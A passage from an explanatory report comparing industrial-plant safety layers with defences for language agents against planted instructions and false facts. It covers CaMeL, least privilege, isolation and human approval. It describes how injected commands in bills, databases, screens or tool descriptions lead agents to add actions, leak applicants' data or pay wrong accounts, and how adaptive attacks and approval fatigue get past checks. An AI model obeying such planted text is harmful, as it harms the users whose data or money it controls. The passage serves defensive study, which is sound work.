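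These systems have a mixed record in incidents. At Buncefield, the independent high-level switch failed at the same time as the gauge it backed up. A switch that acts only in an emergency can stay broken for a long time unless somebody tests it. At Natanz, however, Stuxnet's makers put great effort into defeating the protection system, which is indirect evidence that it would otherwise have limited the damage.

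### Mechanical limits and manual operation

In Cyber-Informed Engineering, which the US Department of Energy and Idaho National Laboratory promote, engineers design out the worst consequences of an attack instead of relying only on keeping intruders out. For example, an overflow pipe near the top of the tank carries excess water to a drain whatever the gauge reads and whatever the PLC commands. In the SWaT plant, a dosing pump too small to push the water's pH below 5 would protect the membranes even if an attacker fully controlled the pH reading.

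The protection has to be physical. The relief valves at Natanz depended on electronic controllers whose calibration the malware may have altered. Malware couldn't recalibrate a spring-loaded valve, where the process allows one. But such a valve can stick, an overflow pipe can clog, and either may be too small for the flow. Each also prevents only the harm it was designed to prevent, so an overflow pipe wouldn't stop an attacker from draining the tank. A small dosing pump might also be inadequate on a day when the water needs more acid.

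Incident records contain little evidence about mechanical limits. When a limit such as an overflow pipe contains an attack, there is no blackout or flood to report, so the records probably underrepresent cases where these limits worked.

The evidence for manual operation is better, at least as a way to recover. It ended both Ukrainian blackouts within hours, though at Maroochy it couldn't prevent a large spill. Switching off the electric stabilizer trim saved one Lion Air crew, but the next crew, with the same bad sensor, didn't switch it off in time. A manual fallback therefore depends on people recognising that they need it.

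This layer also depends on operators having true information. The heating staff in Lviv had lost their monitoring, and ships' officers now have fewer instruments that work without satellite signals. Software that replaces routine work may gradually weaken this layer, because operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill.

### Planning before reading

For language agents, the closest equivalent of network separation is to decide what to do before reading anything a stranger could have written. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file:

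1. A planning model sees the request, but not the file, and writes a short program: open the file, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the amount and account number.
4. The software labels each value with its *provenance*, meaning where it came from, and with who may read it.
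5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks those labels and allows or refuses the call.

A command hidden in the bill reaches only the second model, which can't act on it. At worst, that model returns a wrong value. CaMeL can therefore rule out added tool calls without having to recognise an attack.

A false fact is a value that is wrong before the program runs. If someone has changed the account number on a bill, the program runs as planned and pays the wrong account. A policy could block payments to any account number that came from an untrusted file, but it would also block payment of genuine bills. If the false fact is a supplier's price, the program may choose the wrong supplier when it compares prices, even though the payment goes to an approved account.

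In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write a branch in advance for each thing that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. False content on the screen couldn't add a new action, but it could make the agent take a branch that suited the attacker, for example one that followed an advertisement. The researchers tried two extra checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a separate model to confirm the first model's reading of the screen. Attacks got past both because the attacker could influence all the inputs to the checks.

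### When protected agents talk to each other

A system can be vulnerable even if each of its agents is protected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted a command in the database.

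The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent without the untrusted label. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted command and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers prove that this gap exists in almost any hierarchy of agents that reads untrusted data, provided the agents can pass one tool's results to another. Their remedy separates each request into instructions and data, and uses software to stop data from entering the instructions. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents.

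| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With labels kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents exploited the gap between the agents. The middle column probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks come from AgentDojo and weren't written to exploit that gap. The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the test is better evidence of the design's value for older models. A stronger, adaptive attacker might make the results in the columns differ again.

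### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the best adaptive test of CaMeL. Its automated attacker rewrites a planted instruction up to six times, using only each version's success rate as feedback. Rewriting raised the success rate against one filter from 0% to 28%, but the rate against CaMeL, the most effective of the ten defences tested, never exceeded 1.8% on any of the five models.

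CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Without any attack, Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 70.2% to 40.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 63.2% to 28.1%. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than light defences such as filters.

Better planners seem to lose less. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance and operations tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Keeping the labels between agents added less than one point to the loss for the strongest two. The planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers must document every tool. They can do this once for a fixed set of tools, but it becomes tedious if users keep adding new ones.

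The drawbacks are greater for agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five separate plans succeeded. With only one plan, the protected agent completed 31 of 109 tasks, or 28%. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks, because it had to prepare for many possible screens.

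Both studies switched off CaMeL's policies and tested only the separation of planning from reading. The policies might stop more attacks, but somebody would have to write them, and they would probably block more legitimate work.

### Least privilege and isolation

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the inbox but doesn't need to send anything. Like a mechanical limit, a missing permission blocks an action regardless of why the agent attempted it, so it is one of the few layers that help against false facts. A spending limit of €100 caps the loss even if the agent believes a false price. Zscaler deliberately set no such limit on its test agent, which paid a fake software site.

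The official guidance on agents illustrates the opposite policy with an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent does. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

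Permissions that suit one set of tasks may not suit another. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent can make during each task. Progent reduced task completion on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. On a collection of more open-ended tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. With ROPE, which checks whether sensitive values came from the user, it completed 43.3%, and adaptive attacks had a 2.9% success rate. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so it needs independent testing.

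Generating permissions automatically creates another problem. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do. An altered description could lead the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool, even if the agent never used the tool described. Progent and another system-level defence, DRIFT, gave incomplete protection, partly because the researchers tailored some descriptions to mislead the software that generates the permissions. Both defences were built to handle commands in tool results and treated tool descriptions as trustworthy. CaMeL's planner also reads tool descriptions, so it may have the same weakness.

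*Isolation* confines an agent or one of its tools to a closed-off part of a computer, so that a failure there can't spread. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify five boundaries that need enforcing: between the agent and its user, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and the outside environment. They argue that a decision should not automatically become an action, because software can still delay or block it before it is carried out.

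Isolation is especially useful for add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 such add-ons that found at least one security flaw in 26.1% of them. But isolation can't prevent harm within the permissions that remain. An isolated payment agent with access to a bank account can still pay the wrong supplier.

### Approval by software and by people

A gate outside the model can block a harmful action even after the agent has accepted a planted instruction. If the attacker plants false facts instead, the gate needs evidence the attacker can't reach, such as readings from the independent meters in Xia's simulation.

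People can judge requests that no written rule covers. They are most likely to catch a planted instruction when the resulting action is unrelated to the task, such as an unexpected transfer during a restaurant search. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and similar models consistently asked for clarification before acting, and suggests training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

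Confirmation works only if people keep reading the requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user will approve harmless requests for about 200 days, on average, before a malicious one appears. People may read less carefully by then, an effect often called approval fatigue. None of the agent experiments described so far measured this effect, so its size remains uncertain, but the misdiagnosed first shutdown at the Saudi refinery gives reason for concern. Users can also turn confirmation off altogether, as Claude for Chrome allows.

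Asking the user to confirm a payment does little against a false fact if the approval screen repeats it. A user who sees the supplier's name, the expected amount and a false account number has no reason to refuse. Phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract would help, because that number didn't come from the altered bill.

### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published the main guidance on AI in plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. It places language models mostly in business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models closer to the machinery.

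Much of CISA's guidance applies the industrial layers of defence to AI. It advises plants to send data out to an AI system without giving that system permanent access to the control network. It also advises them to limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI's performance drops. CISA recommends teaching staff to check AI output against other sensors, or against what they can see, hear and feel. These checks are especially useful against false readings because they provide evidence from outside the system. But CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice, and that relying on AI may weaken the manual skills they would then need.

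Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom followed in May 2026 with guidance on agents generally. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies also want people to keep approving high-impact actions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended further controls, which may include live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

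The May guidance acknowledges that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, which is hard to reconcile with limiting them to low-risk tasks. Neither document reports tests of the layers it recommends. Their recommendations are best read as engineering judgment, much of it carried over from older systems, where it has a longer track record.

### Whether a limited agent is still useful

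*Learning to Inject* objects that designs like CaMeL give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. The objection is strongest when the agent must read something to learn what actions to take, as when a user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list. Ma and colleagues found such requests the easiest to attack. With no defence, the built-in AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent and DRIFT resisted attacks on these requests largely because they often permitted only reading, which also prevents an agent from carrying out the genuine items on the list.

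One reply is that few of an agent's actions can do serious harm, so developers could leave searching, reading and drafting unrestricted and apply the strict checks only to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AgentDojo's banking tasks give this some support. Although 13 of the 16 tasks may require the agent to move money or change an account, most steps within a task only look something up, and confirming each payment once seems a reasonable burden. However, these are test tasks chosen partly because an attacker would care about them, so they can't show how often real users ask for payments or account changes.

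The reply works less well for data theft and physical control. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked information while answering an ordinary question, and nobody would have classed that answer as a dangerous action. In physical control, harm can build up from many small adjustments that each look harmless. Engineers deal with that by limiting the total effect, for example with an overflow pipe. A daily spending cap similarly limits the total effect of a purchasing agent and only slightly reduces its flexibility.

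### The layers compared

| Layer | What it stops | Help against false readings or false facts | What defeats it | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants** | | | | |
| Network separation | Intruders arriving from the internet or office computers | Only if the attacker needs the network | Shared or forgotten connections, physical tampering | Incidents show failures, while successes seldom become public |
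| Physics-based detectors | Readings that contradict the process model | Yes, if some readings remain true | False readings that agree with each other | Many experiments, mostly short |
| Safety instrumented system | Dangerous conditions that the main controller misses | Yes, with its own sensors | Shared sensors, reprogramming, unnoticed faults | Rated for faults, with mixed results in incidents |
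| Mechanical limits | One particular physical harm, whatever the software does | Yes | Wear, blockage, wrong size, other kinds of harm | Little public evidence from attacks |
| Manual operation | Prolonged loss of control | Yes, if staff can see the true state | Missing information, lost skills, too little time | Restored power in Ukraine, too slow at Maroochy |
| **Language agents** | | | | |
| Filters and trained resistance | Most familiar planted instructions | Little | Adaptive attacks | Extensively, including adaptive attacks |
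| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | Planted instructions that would add actions | None from planning alone, some from provenance policies | False values, misleading screens, labels lost between agents | Several benchmarks, one with adaptive attacks |
| Least privilege | Actions outside the agent's permissions | Limits the damage | Harm within the permissions, badly written policies | Benchmarks, with very different costs |
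| Isolation | Spread to other files, tools and systems | Limits the damage | Harm within the remaining permissions | Little evidence specific to these attacks |
| Gate outside the model | Actions that break a rule or contradict its evidence | Yes, with independent evidence | Evidence the attacker can alter, wrong records | A few simulations |
| Human confirmation | Actions that look wrong to the user | Only if the person checks elsewhere | Habit, haste, false information on the approval screen | Little evidence on long-term use |
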